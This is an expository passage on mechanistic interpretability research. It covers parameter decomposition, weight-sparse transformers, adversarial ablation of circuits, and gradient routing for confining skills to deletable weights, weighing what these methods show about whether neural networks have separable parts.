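If a piece has its own function, it should be possible to change that function without changing the rest of the model, as Woodward's modularity requires. The team chose a piece that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced the direction it writes with the one that raises the logit of "o", so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face.

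The edit worked, but it also changed some of the model's other predictions. LoRA trained on 947 examples got the same result while changing other predictions less, both in nearby text and elsewhere. When trained on only 10 examples, LoRA changed other predictions less than the manual edit did in nearby text, but not in text in general. Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model had a few dedicated pieces. An edit that needs no training examples could still be useful where examples are scarce.

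### Criticism and larger models

In a forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". A reader observed that the method relies on each piece mattering for only a few tokens. The reply was that VPD can find pieces that are nearly always in use, such as the pair that attends to recent tokens, but that it would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer that were all active on every token, or two circuits that were always active together.

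This limitation matters for the dispute with the holists because VPD assumes that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input. If this assumption had been false and the model had needed most of its pieces for every token, the importances would have stayed high or the outputs would have been wrong. But if VPD fails on another network, that network might be inseparable, or it might have separate parts that are active all the time.

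In a September 2026 survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues noted that no third party had audited these decompositions. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. This overlap causes accidental connections, and one reason to decompose weights is to separate them from the intended ones. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether the methods do this on a network where the accidental connections are known. The largest model decomposed this way in the survey is the VPD team's own, with 67 million parameters.

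Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, tried VPD on single matrices of GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5. The original version of VPD didn't reproduce the models' predictions well enough for them to compare circuits, but a version trained to match each matrix's own output did. VPD was a rival to their own method, so they may not have used the best settings for it.

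Their method writes a weight matrix as the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

W ≈ A × B

Each unit in the middle reads from a few entries of the input through A and writes to a few entries of the output through B. Finding these matrices takes less than 1% of the data needed to train a transcoder or VPD to the same accuracy, and a variant uses no data. The method worked on a single matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, a model 400 times larger than the one decomposed with VPD, and on all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small at once, after some further training. Circuits made of these units needed fewer connections than circuits from the other methods.

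Yan and colleagues work at a larger scale but use a weaker test. They check a circuit by replacing all the units outside it with their averages at the same time, and then by replacing only the units inside it. They don't require every combination of units outside the circuit to be removable.

### Training a network with few connections

Researchers can train a network to have few connections from the start, instead of searching a dense network for sparse parts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this by forcing most of the weights to be zero. A neuron that reads 5 entries of the residual stream instead of 768 has far fewer connections to explain.

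They extracted the smallest circuits they could for a set of simple tasks, both from sparse models and from dense models that predicted text about equally well. The circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller on average. When they removed only the circuit from a sparse model, performance on the task fell severely, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

According to Yan and colleagues, who cite the OpenAI paper, a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar capability, both to train and to run.

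*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers each have an understandable role. This was not true of dense models, including Pythia-70M.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing, ordinary dense model, with linear maps called bridges that convert each model's activations into the other's. A run can then switch between sparse and dense layers and still predict text well. This might let researchers use a readable model to explain an unreadable one. But networks can reach similar outputs by different means, as the work on distillation suggested, so a working bridge doesn't prove that both models compute an answer in the same way.

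### Small circuits that leave out most of the work

Critics have objected that the circuits in weight-sparse models may be interpretable but unfaithful to the model, because a search for the smallest working circuit can succeed by removing parts whose effects cancel.

Suppose that part A adds 3 to the logit difference between the right and the wrong answer, B adds 2 and C subtracts 4. The total is 1, so the model is right by a small margin. If we keep only A, the difference is 3, and this circuit does better than the full model. If we remove only A, the difference is −2, and the model is wrong. A therefore passes the tests for being sufficient and necessary, which makes B and C seem irrelevant even though the model's answer depends on all three parts. If we remove only B, the difference is 3 − 4 = −1, and the model is wrong again.

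Given "The princess lost", Bushnaq and colleagues' small model predicts "her" with a probability of 59%. They looked for the fewest pieces of the model that would preserve this prediction when all the others were removed, and six were enough. The six are easy to understand. Four carry the information that the subject is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to "lost" by predicting a pronoun. With only these six, the probability of "her" rose to 90%. The same six also produced "her" after "The lady lost".

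Then the team used an adversarial search to choose which of the other pieces to remove, and the probability of "her" fell below 0.05%. When they searched again for a small circuit, this time under adversarial masks, the result had 150 pieces instead of six. Adversarial masks still lowered the probability to 44%, so the larger circuit was incomplete too.

The six pieces are real, since they also have some of the strongest effects in the larger circuit. But they don't suppress other pathways that would predict different words, which some of the other pieces must do in the intact model. The circuit for a similar sentence about a prince had 160 pieces, 95 of which also appeared in the princess circuit at the same positions.

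Bushnaq and colleagues think the problem probably affects any method that finds circuits by removing everything else in a fixed way, which includes much of the published work. They make the same criticism of learned weight masks. If a weight is unnecessary, removing half of it should be as harmless as removing all of it, but methods that use the learned mask directly don't test for this.

Adversarial ablation offers a better test of weight-sparse circuits, but doesn't by itself settle the objection to them. Gao and colleagues' checks for sufficiency and necessity don't rule out a case like A, B and C. Under an adversarial search, their circuits would probably grow, and so would those in dense models. The important question is whether the sparse circuits would still be many times smaller.

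### Confining a skill to weights that can be deleted

Weight-sparse training leaves few connections but doesn't determine where the network learns each skill. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) choose that location in advance. Ordinary training lets every text adjust every weight, but in gradient routing the researcher labels certain texts and lets them adjust only a chosen group of weights. If virology texts can adjust only one block of weights, the model should learn most of its virology there, and deleting that block after training should remove that knowledge.

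Cloud and colleagues found that skills still became concentrated in the chosen weights when only part of the relevant data was labelled. This may be because block B, once it handles virology well, leaves little error for the other weights to correct on unlabelled virology texts.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a refined version called selective gradient masking. They removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on the English Wikipedia, and one of two languages from a model trained on artificial bilingual text. When some of the labels were wrong, the method gave a better trade-off between removing the target knowledge and keeping the rest than leaving the labelled texts out of the training data. Restoring the knowledge of biology took seven times as many training steps as it did after a method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model.

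The slow relearning suggests that little knowledge of biology remained outside the deleted weights, which was the purpose of the training. It doesn't show that the deleted block is internally simple or that anyone understands how it works.

### Separable by training or separable already

Gradient routing and weight-sparse training show that a network can learn language and still have parts that researchers can remove or interpret separately. This contradicts the strongest form of holism, according to which no capable network could have such parts. But Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote about the large models that companies build, and nobody trains those to be separable. Training a model to store its knowledge of biology in one place gives no evidence about where an ordinary model stores it.

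Weight-sparse models are highly inefficient, which suggests that efficient networks need dense connections. This doesn't imply that the holists are right, because a densely connected network can still be separable. All four weights in the sentiment and formality network are non-zero, yet it divides perfectly into two pieces. Training it to be weight-sparse would force each neuron to store only one of the two quantities, which separability doesn't require. Part of the inefficiency of weight-sparse models may come from restrictions like this, and part from the loss of superposition.

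The results from VPD are more relevant because the model it decomposed was trained in the ordinary way. About 2% of the live pieces were enough to predict text fairly well, and the number of pieces was stable. Both findings are evidence that ordinary networks have separable parts. The drastic effects of adversarial masks are evidence that the parts are not as clean as those the method is designed to find, though some of those effects may be accidental interference that a strict search exploits. Only one model, with 67 million parameters, has been decomposed in full, so these results are suggestive at best for models thousands of times larger.

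Gradient routing could help test how far to trust such decompositions. Researchers could train one network with a skill confined to known weights and another that learns the same skill in the ordinary way, then run VPD on both without labeling which is which. If VPD found a clean boundary around the skill in the first network but not in the second, that would be evidence that the skill is not cleanly separable in the second. If it found an equally clean boundary in both, the skill would be separable in the ordinary network too.
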